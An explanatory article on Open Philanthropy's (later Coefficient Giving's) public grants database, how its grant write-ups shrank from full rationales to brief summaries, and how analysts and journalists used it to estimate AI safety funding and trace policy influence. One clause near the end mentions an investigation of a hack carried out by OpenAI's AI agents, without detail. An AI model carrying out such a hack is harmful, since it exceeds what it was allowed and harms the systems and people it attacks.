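# Open Philanthropy's public grants database and the disclosure of AI safety funding

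## From explaining every grant to short summaries, 2012 to mid-2025

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is an American grantmaking organisation. It advises Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, on how to give away nearly all of their fortune. Open Philanthropy investigates possible recipients and recommends grants, and most of the money comes from the couple's foundation, Good Ventures. It is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, the research and policy work meant to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm.

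Open Philanthropy began inside GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded to find the most effective charities and recommend them to the public. By 2012, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Giving in the Light of Reason*, GiveWell and Good Ventures were running a joint research project called GiveWell Labs. It became the Open Philanthropy Project and separated from GiveWell in 2017. By 2018 it had given about $51 million to about a dozen universities and non-profits working on AI safety. Its habit of publishing also came from GiveWell, which needs to publish because strangers have to decide whether to trust its recommendations. An adviser to one wealthy couple has less need to, a view that Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy in its early years, had come to share by 2016.

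Open Philanthropy kept a single searchable database of its grants until November 2025, when it was split into separate fund lists. Its list of AI grants showed each grant's title, recipient, focus area, amount and date. Most grants also had their own page. *Epoch — General Support (2022)* is a typical short one. It lists $1,960,000 awarded in June 2022, with a sentence on the purpose of the grant and another on Epoch, a research group that studies trends in machine learning. Between 2012 and 2025, such descriptions of what the money pays for largely replaced rationales, which give the funder's reasons for choosing the recipient and the sum.

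### The early practice and its costs

In an early interview, Candid's *Transparency Chat*, a GiveWell representative promised that the project would publish its research and reasoning, reports on its grants, and detailed follow-up on the projects it funded. Until September 2016, Open Philanthropy published in-depth accounts of most grants, including its hopes and reservations. When staff decided to write little, they linked to a standing explanation that writing takes time and that some grantees dislike what the funder would want to say. Staff also wanted to be able to write little in such cases without it seeming extremely unusual.

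*Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016* (Karnofsky, 2016) reported that the organisation had fallen behind on public writing in 2015 but was now publishing its accounts of grants fairly consistently, a few months after recommending them. In the same post, Karnofsky made AI risk a major priority for 2016, after a grant of about $1.2 million to support a Future of Life Institute research programme. This timing matters for anyone using the database to study AI safety, because the great majority of the organisation's AI grants came after it had stopped routinely explaining grants.

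Karnofsky (2014) had already written at length about why explaining was hard in *Challenges of Transparency*, where he said he no longer found it mysterious that foundations publish so little. Anything published under GiveWell's name could damage its reputation. Readers checked only the occasional claim, so nearly every claim had to hold up, and GiveWell had a staff member other than the author vet most pages before publication. Yet giving decisions always involve guesswork. One funder told him they kept their reasoning private because it fell short of academic standards.

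Reporting frankly on how a grant turned out also meant judging the grantee in public, and good organisations may avoid a funder who makes them look bad. GiveWell therefore showed grantees its drafts and sometimes negotiated over the wording for weeks or months. It let grantees retract non-public information, and it hesitated to publish anything that made a grantee highly uncomfortable. Because hardly any other funder asked for this, senior staff on both sides had to spend time working out what GiveWell wanted to publish. Karnofsky thought the same transparency would take far less effort if the practice were even moderately common. If he was right, publishing takes the most effort for the first funder to do it, and would take less than that funder's experience suggests if every funder published.

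In 2014 he still thought the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. Writing for the public improved the staff's thinking, partly because grantees corrected staff mistakes. Readers could spot-check any claim they doubted, which made the claims they didn't check more credible. New donors, who had very little to read about how to give well, could also learn from what the staff published.

### The change of September 2016

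Two years later, Karnofsky (2016) announced in *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* that Open Philanthropy had stopped writing in detail about every grant. He gave several reasons, starting with the nature of the grants. GiveWell looks for charities whose case rests on evidence that anyone can verify. Open Philanthropy had dropped that requirement to make riskier bets, and its staff now relied heavily on conversations with experts. For example, two blog posts on why AI deserved philanthropic money had taken Karnofsky more than 70 hours, plus time from many colleagues, and still gave only a broad outline of the case. Because a general audience could not see the whole argument, it offered few helpful criticisms, and the useful ones came from people who already knew the field.

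Some fields were also contested. Opponents of a policy grant could use a published plan to anticipate the grantee's next steps, and staff risked harassment. In AI, the worry was that people would misread the funder, some as an anti-technology alarmist and others as overconfident and obsessed with technology. Karnofsky believed the organisation had mostly managed this risk, though this took great care over every public statement.

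A change in working practice added to the work of publishing explanations. Program officers, who find and investigate grants, had written one document that both made the case to colleagues and informed the public. Now they wrote only for colleagues, and other staff wrote the public version. This saved the officers time, but it made the public version an extra job with no internal use. Karnofsky had claimed in 2014 that one benefit of writing was that it sharpened the staff's thinking. That benefit now came mainly from the unpublished internal document.

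Under the new default, staff would still write in detail about many grants, those that were representative of their strategy or otherwise interesting. For most of the rest, the database would show the date, amount and recipient, with a link to the focus area. In rare cases staff would hold back even those facts until they had decided how to discuss the grant. The database left out some giving altogether, such as gifts that staff advised Good Ventures on but that fell outside the organisation's focus areas. Karnofsky also wrote that the organisation was using the word "transparency" less, because he thought it implied completeness, and preferred "openness" and "information sharing".

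He claimed that essentially all the benefits he most valued would survive the drop in volume. This is plausible for the one he cared about most by 2016, helping others understand the big picture of how the staff think, because a modest number of well-chosen write-ups can do that together with the blog posts and annual reviews. It is less plausible for spot-checking. A reader who doubted a particular grant could now find the reasons only if the staff had chosen to write about it, and a sample picked by the people under scrutiny is weak evidence about the grants they left out.

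The claim also depended on detailed accounts remaining common, and they became scarce. Grilo (2024), in *Should the main text of the write-ups of Open Philanthropy's large grants*, looked at the write-up of the largest grant in each of the database's 30 areas as of February 2024. Excluding headings and stock phrases, 23 of the 30 write-ups had one paragraph of main text, and the mean was 2.5. The grants averaged $14.2 million in 2022 dollars. Paragraphs are a crude unit, and Grilo counted a whole bulleted list as one, but few rationales for a grant of that size fit in a paragraph.

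Open Philanthropy could have explained fewer grants without readers losing so much information. In the discussion below Grilo's post, a commenter called Jason asked what would happen if a funder wrote better accounts of about a tenth of its grants, picked at random after it had made its decisions. He had in mind funders that make many modest grants, but the idea also applies to Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky's case against explaining every grant doesn't count against it, except where a grant is too sensitive to discuss at all.

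### How a grant reached the database

By the mid-2020s, Open Philanthropy followed a set routine for publishing grants, which it described on its website. After approving a grant, staff considered whether to publish a page for it. If they decided to, the communications team drafted the text, and the grant investigator, the staff member who had examined the proposal, corrected and approved it. The investigator could then send it to the grantee, but did not have to. This process was much lighter than the months of negotiation Karnofsky described in 2014, and it suited text that contained little to dispute. Publication could still be delayed because a grantee wanted to issue a press release or launch a website first, or because there was a backlog of pages. Staff sometimes put similar grants on one page.

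Open Philanthropy said it published almost all of its grants, without giving a figure, and gave three examples of reasons to withhold one: the grantee might live under a government with a history of targeting people who run charitable projects, publicity might help the grantee's political opponents prepare, or the grantee might ask for privacy. In 2016, Karnofsky had written mostly of delay, with staff holding back a sensitive entry until they knew how to present it. The later text instead describes grants that the organisation does not publish, with no suggestion that it eventually will.

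In 2023 Open Philanthropy also stopped naming most individuals who received grants. The grant pages still showed the amount and focus area, so the totals were unaffected. Staff removed names from some older pages too, which means a page from the field's early years may now contain less information than when it was published.

### A long page and a short one

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) published its reasons for recommending a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, which was founded in 2015 and was then a non-profit laboratory. The money was for general support, but Open Philanthropy expected the benefit to come from Karnofsky joining OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee its work on safety and governance. Staff regarded OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as the two industry groups that best combined top researchers, work at the frontier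 and an explicit aim of building transformative AI. They thought close involvement with such a group was one of their best ways to get more safety research done, both inside the laboratory and, by making the work respectable, outside it.

They also expected the size of the grant to surprise people. They argued that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, a laboratory building it would probably matter far more than groups that worked only on reducing risk. They were willing to pay a lot for a small chance of a very large effect. OpenAI had other funding, so they did not need to worry about supplying too much of its budget. But they added that communicating their full thinking on the point would be prohibitively difficult.

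Open Philanthropy had mild but specific reservations about OpenAI. It had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely, because some breakthroughs might need to stay secret. By 2017 it knew of no clear disagreement, but expected that some might arise. The staff committed to informal reviews every year and a deeper one before any renewal, to assess whether OpenAI was a significant positive force for reducing risk and whether their own involvement was helping to make it one. They did not promise to publish these reviews.

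Open Philanthropy disclosed under a separate heading that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. OpenAI staff had reviewed the text before publication, which is relevant to its praise of OpenAI's leadership.

The published detail allowed outsiders to argue with the decision, and Hoffman (2017) did so within weeks in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. By his count, the grant exceeded all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He reasoned that OpenAI had little need of the money and concluded that its real gain was endorsement as a safety venture. Whether or not he was right about the motives, he could test a stated reason against the amounts in the database, and his argument needed both. He could not see how the staff had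 weighed this grant against other uses of $30 million, or what odds they gave it.

The page for Timaeus, a research group, gives an outsider far less information. Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* lists an amount of $1,557,000, an award date of January 2025 and a two-sentence description. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling that amount for operating expenses. Timaeus uses singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models such as neural networks learn, to study how training data and a model's architecture shape its behaviour in new situations. The only rationale given is that this could lead to valuable applications in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Open Philanthropy carried the same two sentences on its own website, so the second listing adds no independent check.

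A reader can add the $1,557,000 to a total for AI safety, assign it to a line of research and look into the recipient. The entry does not show how the sum is divided between the two grants, how many months it covers or what share of Timaeus's budget it supplies. It also leaves out who investigated the proposal, what doubts they had and what result would count as success, so critics have no basis for an objection like Hoffman's.

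The contrast is partly due to the choice of grants. Open Philanthropy wrote about the OpenAI grant at length because it was so large and its structure so unusual, while the Timaeus funding was about a twentieth as large. But size doesn't explain all of the difference, because Grilo found that most of the largest grants also had a single paragraph.

According to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, Open Philanthropy generally stopped disclosing personal ties in its public accounts from August 2017 and removed most of the old disclosures, citing the privacy of staff and grantees. It kept a few that people had already discussed elsewhere or that were important to the case for a grant. Investigators still had to report their ties internally. The legal team then listed the material conflicts, for which Open Philanthropy prescribed steps ranging from telling the other approvers to bringing in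 an independent reviewer or having the investigator stand aside. This procedure may well be sound, but an outsider reading the Timaeus entry cannot tell whether there was no tie to report or whether staff dealt with one privately.

### Praise and complaint

The Stanford Social Innovation Review called Open Philanthropy "radically transparent", arguably more so than any other big foundation, and noted that it had published a 2,000-word post to explain why it would be less open. Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist who also sat on GiveWell's board, considered its "preposterously long and complex blog posts" a virtue. The magazine criticized only the financial disclosure. Nobody can trace a grant made through a donor-advised fund, an account held at another charity, back to the original donor. And because Open Philanthropy was a limited liability company, it did not disclose its operating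 costs or top salaries, which private foundations must disclose. Alexander Berger, then a managing director, said each of the couple's several legal entities existed for a reason, and the magazine cited tax as one.

Complaints about thin rationales came mostly from people close to Open Philanthropy, on the Effective Altruism Forum. Open Philanthropy is the main funder of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. In the sharpest complaint, *Questions about OP grant to Helena*, a forum member asked in 2023 why Helena had received $500,000 for biosecurity when it had no evident record in health security. The writer was glad that Open Philanthropy had listed the grant, since otherwise nobody could have asked about it, but found "zero practical transparency" about what it paid for.

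The grant's investigator, who led the biosecurity programme, replied that he had taken up references, considered similar concerns and decided that the grant was worth making as a bet with a small chance of a large success. He added that he had no conflict of interest and that his contact with Helena amounted to three phone calls and some email. Another reader objected that this amounted to saying he had done due diligence. The objection seems fair as to the grant's merits, though the reply did settle the suspicion of favouritism. Others asked why anyone expected more, since Open Philanthropy had never promised to justify each grant in public and the Hewlett Foundation would probably decline such a request. Jason answered that a charity which accepts tax advantages also accepts wider scrutiny. A third commenter doubted that this applied, because the biosecurity money came from a private individual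 through a company.

The best defence of short summaries came from a forum member called MathiasKB, in response to Grilo's 2024 post. He had seen some of the internal analyses, thought them pretty good and wished they were public. But he predicted that if they were published, people would find factual errors, call the work irresponsible and demand reform of the whole movement. Reducing the errors would take more effort than it was worth. Other commenters pointed to GiveWell, which publishes its cost-effectiveness models, has changed its estimates many times after public criticism and has even dropped whole programmes. People trust it more for that. The comparison is imperfect, because GiveWell has to persuade the public while Tuna and Moskovitz can ask for any document they like. Still, it is the nearest thing to a test of MathiasKB's prediction, and it suggests he was wrong. Jason added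 that Open Philanthropy could publish something much longer than one paragraph but much shorter than a full internal analysis. He also argued that an error in a five-paragraph rationale would be more likely to matter, since only the main considerations would fit.

No one from Open Philanthropy joined that discussion, but a commenter linked to Karnofsky's 2016 post, which addresses much of the concern about the work of writing explanations and the risk of misreading. The post is a weaker answer to another commenter, David T, who suggested publishing parts of the grantee's own application, which would take almost no extra writing.

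David T also complained that grants were published late. His example was Wytham Abbey, a conference venue near Oxford bought largely with Open Philanthropy's money. The forum had argued hotly about it before Open Philanthropy published even a one-paragraph summary. The staff member who had investigated that grant said the organisation typically aimed to publish within three months of a grant's first payment and was working through a backlog of older grants. Karnofsky had reported a similar interval of a few months in April 2016, when most pages still gave a full account of the reasons for a grant.

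## What analysts learned from the database about AI safety funding

Even without rationales, the database let outsiders estimate how much money AI safety received each year, what kinds of work the money paid for and how much the field depended on one funder. Their estimates vary widely, largely because of choices analysts have to make before adding up the grants.

### From a list of grants to an estimate

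An analyst has to decide which grants count as AI safety, because the focus areas Open Philanthropy gave its grants match that category only loosely. In 2019, for example, it listed $2,652,500 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI alignment, under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". It listed $4,795,803 for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that encourages people to work on AI safety, under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". Filtering for the AI label therefore misses the larger grant, but adding the capacity-building label also brings in money meant for other risks.

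The AI label also covered both technical research and policy, so an analyst interested in only one had to read the descriptions and sort the grants by hand. For example, Open Philanthropy gave $5.5 million in 2023 to RAND, a large American think tank. The grant fell under AI risk, but Open Philanthropy described its purpose as a technology policy training programme and a fund for research useful to policymakers. It therefore belongs in a total for AI risk but not in a total for technical safety research.

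Annual totals from the database can also mislead, because it showed the whole amount of a grant at its award date, even if the money had to last for years. In 2021, for instance, Open Philanthropy awarded about $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which makes funding look too high in 2021 and too low in the next four years. An analyst can spread such a grant over its term, if the grant's page gives one, or average the totals for several years.

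Analysts can also count the same money twice. Open Philanthropy supplied about 40% of the 2022 income of the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects. An analyst who adds up both funders' grants counts Open Philanthropy's dollars once when they enter the fund and again when they leave it. Merging grant lists carries a similar risk. The RAND gift, for example, also has an entry on the website of the foundation Good Ventures, titled *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*.

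Estimating funding for the whole field also requires figures for funders other than Open Philanthropy. Some publish grant lists, but for others analysts have to use announcements, private information or guesses.

### Estimates for 2019 to 2024

80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) put spending on AI risk at about $40 million in 2019, a tenth of its $416 million estimate for effective altruism as a whole. Its author averaged Open Philanthropy's grants over 2017 to 2019 because they were so uneven, then made small adjustments to reach about $260 million a year across all causes. Most of the rest came from GiveWell's figures. For other donors to long-term causes and to the movement itself, the author added up donations from the medium-sized donors they knew of, rounded the total up to $30 million and divided it among causes based on their impressions.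 The article described its figures as extremely rough.

A large grant raises an annual average even when it is spread over several years. Besides the $30 million for OpenAI in 2017, Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy think tank, ahead of its launch in 2019, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). If 80,000 Hours counted both as AI grants, they added about $28 million a year to its average, and independent groups doing technical safety research received far less than $40 million a year.

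80,000 Hours used the estimate to answer a complaint that AI dominated effective altruism. It added the labour of the movement's most committed members, guessing that each person's work was worth $100,000 a year. About 430 of them worked on AI, and counting their labour raised AI's share of money and labour combined to 13%. People at a 2020 meeting of the movement's leaders had wanted 28%, so on these figures AI was getting less than half the share they favoured.

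For *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, McAleese (2023) wrote code to analyse Open Philanthropy's grants database and the grant records of several other funders, and linked to the code so that readers could check the work. McAleese updated the results in January 2025. The count covered research on risks from advanced AI and left out concerns such as privacy, fairness and jobs. To avoid double counting, McAleese removed Open Philanthropy's grants to the Long-Term Future Fund from Open Philanthropy's total.

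By this count, Open Philanthropy had spent about $336 million on AI safety since 2017, around 12% of the $2.8 billion it had given to all causes. Its average AI safety grant was $1.67 million, but the median was about $257,000, so a few very large grants made up much of the total. McAleese wrote the overview partly for people seeking funding, for whom the median was more useful than the average. The median grant was $100,000 at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes the technology investor Jaan Tallinn's money, and $25,000 at the Long-Term Future Fund.

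McAleese put Open Philanthropy's AI safety spending at about $46 million in 2023. In a comment accompanying the update, McAleese put the 2024 figure at $63.6 million, out of $111.2 million from all the funders counted. Total funding in the chart rose by about $13 million a year on average.

Older estimates are hard to combine with this series. McAleese cites one from the Centre for Effective Altruism that put the whole field's spending in 2017 at about $9 million. One year's share of the three-year OpenAI grant was $10 million, so the estimate must have left out at least part of that grant. Whether a grant to a company building advanced AI counts as safety spending affects the 2017 total more than all the other grants combined.

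Estimates of 2024 funding still depended partly on whether they included spending by companies. One reader of McAleese's post had projected $189 million for that year, including $30 million spent by AI companies on their own safety teams and $20 million from a British government task force. McAleese left both out of the 2024 count. The reader had also projected $30 million from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit with a very large cryptocurrency donation to spend, but McAleese later estimated $5 million. McAleese separately estimated company spending at about $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million, by multiplying the likely size of four safety teams by typical salaries and doubling the result to cover other costs.

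In October 2024, Barnes looked only at what Open Philanthropy had funded in technical AI safety that year. He found $28 million in grants, 68% of it for evaluations and benchmarking, which measure what AI models can do and how they behave. That left about $9 million for all other technical research, including attempts to understand how models work internally and to train them to behave well.

If the published grants were a fair sample, Open Philanthropy was concentrating heavily on evaluations. But missing grants could change the percentage a lot. If the database was missing another $28 million in technical grants, for example, the true share for evaluations could be anywhere from 34%, if none of that money was for evaluations, to 84%, if all of it was. The missing grants may not resemble the published ones, because a funder might well publish similar grants together and leave others for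 later.

### Three figures for 2024

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) reports that the organisation committed $168 million in 2024 across its "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding work". That is six times Barnes's figure for the same year and more than two and a half times McAleese's.

| Source | Date of figure | What it covers | Amount for 2024 |
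|---|---|---|---|
| Barnes | October 2024 | Published grants for technical AI safety | $28 million |
| McAleese | January 2025 | Published Open Philanthropy grants for AI safety | $63.6 million |
| Coefficient Giving | September 2026 | Commitments for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million |

Some of the gap must come from differences in scope. Fieldbuilding means training people and setting up organisations, and Open Philanthropy put much of this work under capacity building, where a filter for AI grants would miss it. Barnes deliberately excluded fieldbuilding that fell outside technical safety. However, Coefficient Giving's wording doesn't mention AI policy, which McAleese's definition could include. If the $168 million excludes policy grants, the like-for-like gap is wider than it looks.

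Publication lag, the time between making a grant and publishing it, also lowered the early counts. Barnes looked at the database with more than two months of the year left. Given Open Philanthropy's three-month publication target and its backlog, many grants from the summer and autumn were probably missing too. McAleese's January update could in principle include the whole calendar year, but few grants from the year's last months would have been public by then.

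An internal total can also include the grants that Open Philanthropy chose not to publish, while an outsider's count never will.

The difference between commitments and payments probably explains less. Coefficient Giving's $168 million is money it had committed, meaning approved, some of which may have reached grantees in later years. But the database also listed each grant's full amount under its award date, so McAleese was also adding up something close to commitments. The distinction matters more to someone who wants to know how much safety researchers had to spend in 2024. It could still affect this comparison if Open Philanthropy approved a grant in December and dated the award in January.

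Outsiders can't tell how much of the $104 million gap between McAleese's figure and Coefficient Giving's comes from each cause. A new count of 2024 grants would help, since pages delayed by an ordinary backlog should have appeared by now. If that count included fieldbuilding and still fell far short of $168 million, unpublished grants would be the most likely explanation. Until then, the early estimates are best read as minimums. Anyone who took them for Open Philanthropy's budget in late 2024 would have thought AI safety had much less funding than it did.

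The figures for other funders have similar problems. By McAleese's count, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $19.86 million in 2024, including $13.2 million for AI safety. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) cites a chart on the fund's website that shows $41 million for the same year.

### How much of the field depends on one funder

The bulletin can be used to make a more recent estimate of Open Philanthropy's share of AI safety funding. Manifund, a platform where people publicly propose projects and donors fund them, updates a table of AI safety funders and how much they give. The 1 November 2026 version lists 2025 amounts above zero for eight funders, including Manifund.

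| Funder | What it is | AI safety giving in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Open Philanthropy until November 2025 | $409 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors | $60 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant process for Jaan Tallinn's money | $35 million |
| Macroscopic | Swiss non-profit | $30 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Pooled fund for urgent projects | about $15 million |
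| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt's science foundation | $10 million |
| Manifund | Open funding platform | $6 million |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2 million |

The amounts add up to about $566 million. Coefficient Giving's share is 409 divided by 566, or roughly 72%.

Its $409 million combines two funds: $324.3 million from one for advanced AI and $85 million from one for opportunities across global catastrophic risks. The second fund isn't solely for AI, so counting all of it overstates the share. Excluding it lowers the share to about 67%, which is too low because some of that money did support AI safety.

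Overlap between rows seems to have little effect on Coefficient Giving's share. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gave $1.75 million through Manifund in 2025, which may appear in both rows, but removing it would barely change the percentage. Missing data has a larger effect. Astralis, a British foundation, has no figure for 2025, although it says it raised and deployed more than $30 million in its first 18 months. If all $30 million fell in 2025, Coefficient Giving's share would drop to about 69%. Funders that disclose little look small in such a table or don't appear in it, which inflates the share of a funder that publishes its grants.

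The $409 million could also be an undercount, since it leaves out any grants that Coefficient Giving had not published. Nor is the total final. An earlier version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* listed $400 million and 226 grants for 2025, compared with 232 grants in the November 2026 version. None of these corrections changes the basic finding that one organisation directed around two-thirds or more of the philanthropic money in the table.

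The table doesn't cover all AI safety spending. It leaves out government research budgets and what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. A researcher at a company may not depend on Coefficient Giving at all, but an independent non-profit that lost that support would have few other places to find as much money.

McAleese's figures, in which Open Philanthropy supplied 57% of the 2024 total, also can't be compared with the 72% to show that the field became more concentrated. McAleese included grants from the US National Science Foundation and OpenAI, and had no separate row for Longview. Replacing Open Philanthropy's $63.6 million with the $168 million it later reported would raise its 2024 share to 78%, turning the apparent increase into a decrease.

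### Journalists and critics

Reporters used the same kind of information to investigate who was influencing AI policy. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Politico said Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Critics quoted in the article feared that the fellows would lead Congress to focus on speculative long-term dangers rather than harms such as bias and misinformation.

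Politico cited "documents and interviews" for its account of the fellowships and didn't name the database, but it probably took at least some of the amounts from Open Philanthropy's public records. For instance, it reported the $5.5 million for RAND and said the think tank's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend it at his discretion, both of which match the grant page. Politico also listed $5.2 million for the Center for AI Safety, which had organised a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and a further $42 million for CSET in 2021. It quoted an Open Philanthropy web page that said fellows would help draft legislation.

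Politico needed sources beyond the grant records for the rest of the story. It found the fellows' placements on Horizon's website and obtained an email in which a RAND researcher shared a proposal for licensing advanced AI and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. The grant page named Luke Muehlhauser as the person who recommended the RAND gift, and Politico reported that he sat on the board of the AI company Anthropic. By then, Karnofsky had married Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Open Philanthropy no longer routinely disclosed such ties, so outsiders had to discover them.

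Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told Politico that the network's influence was "all kind of hidden". Fortune (2023) went further in its summary, describing Open Philanthropy as "covertly wielding influence". That overstates the secrecy of the funding, much of which Open Philanthropy had disclosed on its own website. The complaint is stronger when applied to the fellows' work in Congress. A grant page can show that Horizon received money, but not which office a fellow later joined, and a lawmaker advised by that fellow has no reason to search a foundation's database. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. Horizon and the offices that hosted its fellows were better placed to provide that than Open Philanthropy.

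Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said that it played no active role in choosing, training or placing the fellows, and that it also funded policy groups that didn't share its concerns. Horizon said it pursued no particular policy and did not screen for belief in long-term AI risk. However, Open Philanthropy said in an August 2022 document that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in catastrophic risks, though it also said that the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

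Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on the fellows since its initial grant of nearly $3 million, because the amount was still changing. The Washington Examiner's later article *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. The article connected the fellowships to controls on AI chip exports to China, but it had weaker evidence of influence than of funding. A senator who introduced a chip bill had hosted a fellow, but his office did not answer when asked whether the fellow had worked on the bill.

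A public list of recipients and amounts therefore exposes grantees to questions about their independence. After Politico's inquiries, RAND, CSET and the Center for a New American Security all had to defend theirs, while a group whose donor nobody could identify would have faced no such questions. The information can be just as useful when a grantee is investigating someone else. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Redwood Research, which had investigated a hack by OpenAI's AI agents, ran on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Readers of the investigation could take that funding into account.

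Policy groups have the most to lose from this attention because their work depends on officials believing they are independent. This gives them an unusually strong reason to ask a funder for privacy, even though it is especially important for the public to know who pays them.

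## Separate fund lists and missing grants, November 2025 to December 2026

When Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, its focus areas became funds, each with its own list of grants. Outside donors who want to support a single cause can join a fund. Most of Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants now appear on the Navigating Transformative AI Fund's list. Others are on the list of the Global Catastrophic Risks (GCR) Opportunities Fund, which also pays for effective altruism groups and work that spans several risks.

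The organisation had already stopped writing grant summaries in mid-2025. Its page on how it publishes grants still links to an archive of the old ones. Visitors can filter each fund list by year, but anyone who wants all the AI safety grants has to combine at least two lists and remove the unrelated grants.

### What Coefficient Giving says it publishes

In *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), Coefficient Giving's director of communications explained the change from Open Philanthropy. When staff chose the old name in 2014, "open" referred partly to their unusual transparency. They published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert and wrote frankly about the possible drawbacks of new hires. This "didn't scale well" as the organisation grew, and openness is now one of several values.

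That is a good reason to stop publishing interview notes, but a weaker one to stop publishing summaries as short as the two sentences on Timaeus. The post does not mention the end of these summaries. It presents the split of the database as part of the move to funds, each of which now has its own page. But a single database could have let users filter by fund, and Coefficient Giving still had the combined data, which it used for the graphic at the top of its new homepage. Each dot in the graphic represents one grant made between July 2012 and July 2025.

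Coefficient Giving has described the coverage of its lists in several ways. Its post about the name mentions "featured grants", which suggests a selection. According to *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, each fund has its own database with the "vast majority" of the grants it has ever made. The privacy policy says only that Coefficient Giving publishes "many grants". As of July 2026, its *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* indicated to grantees that it publishes basic information about all grants by default, including the rationale.

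The lists fit the "vast majority" description better than "featured grants", since 189 AI grants for 2025 are too many for a selection of highlights. The promise of a rationale seems to be left over from the years when grants had summaries. The summaries may not have ended all at once, though. Longterm Wiki (2026), an outside database, has a record of a $10 million grant to RAND dated September 2025, which it took from Coefficient Giving's fund pages. The record includes a description of the work, which is to develop better ways of testing AI systems for dangerous capabilities.

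When Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, it changed what it writes about its grants more than which grants it withholds. Before then, according to Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages*, staff explained why they had made each grant they published. Coefficient Giving now commits only to database entries. It says it publishes the "vast majority" of its grants, where Open Philanthropy said "almost all", and it keeps much the same exceptions, though it now calls them rare. It typically publishes a grant within a few months of making it, but sometimes waits for the grantee's announcement.

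Coefficient Giving has also reduced the number of staff who must approve a grant. In September 2026, it reported that a typical grant needed active sign-off from only one person besides the main investigator. Staff had cut steps that caused delay, especially for grants they considered clearly good enough. The organisation expects transformative AI soon and may well be right that speed is worth the risk of more mistakes. But the public lost the published reasons for grants at about the time that fewer staff had to examine them.

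### Fund lists and commitments

The same September post gave totals for what the organisation had committed to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding. In the 1 November 2026 version of its bulletin, Manifund compared these totals with the fund lists, based on a mid-October check of the lists.

| Year | Navigating Transformative AI list | GCR Opportunities list | Coefficient Giving's stated commitments |
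|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 189 grants, $324.3 million | 43 grants, $85.0 million | $351 million |
| 2026 | 75 grants, $240.6 million | 13 grants, $46.3 million | $352 million in August alone |

Manifund took the 2025 figure of $351 million as evidence that the public record was incomplete, because it exceeds the total for the whole AI fund. But when Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, it divided its capacity-building work between the two funds, so some of the fieldbuilding grants in the $351 million may be on the GCR Opportunities list. About $27 million of such grants would explain the gap without any grants missing from the public record.

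Policy grants have the opposite effect. The AI fund took over a focus area that included policy, but Coefficient Giving didn't mention policy when it described the $351 million in commitments. Every policy grant on the fund's list therefore reduces how much of the $324.3 million can be counted toward those commitments. The 2025 record could be nearly complete or missing tens of millions of dollars.

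It is still a much closer match than the early counts for 2024, probably because Coefficient Giving had more than nine months after the end of the year to publish its grants.

Differences in scope cannot explain the gap for 2026. Even if every grant on both lists counted as AI safety, they would total $287 million, $65 million less than Coefficient Giving committed in August. The organisation expected to commit more than $1 billion over the year. An analyst who looked only at the AI fund's list would have concluded that its giving was falling slightly rather than growing, because at the pace of the published grants it would give about $300 million in 2026, slightly less than in 2025.

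Publication lag is the obvious explanation, since August was less than three months before Manifund's update. Investments could be another. Manifund reports that Coefficient Giving also invests in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies and by default donates its shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. The donations are meant to keep its funding of AI policy independent of any financial interest in companies that policy would affect. Coefficient Giving expects to have invested hundreds of millions of dollars this way by the end of 2027, according to the foundation.

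Coefficient Giving's publishing rule covers grants and some contracts, such as those for research that anyone can use, but does not mention investments. If the $352 million included any, they might never appear on the AI fund's list. Coefficient Giving did not break down the August figure, so this is a guess.

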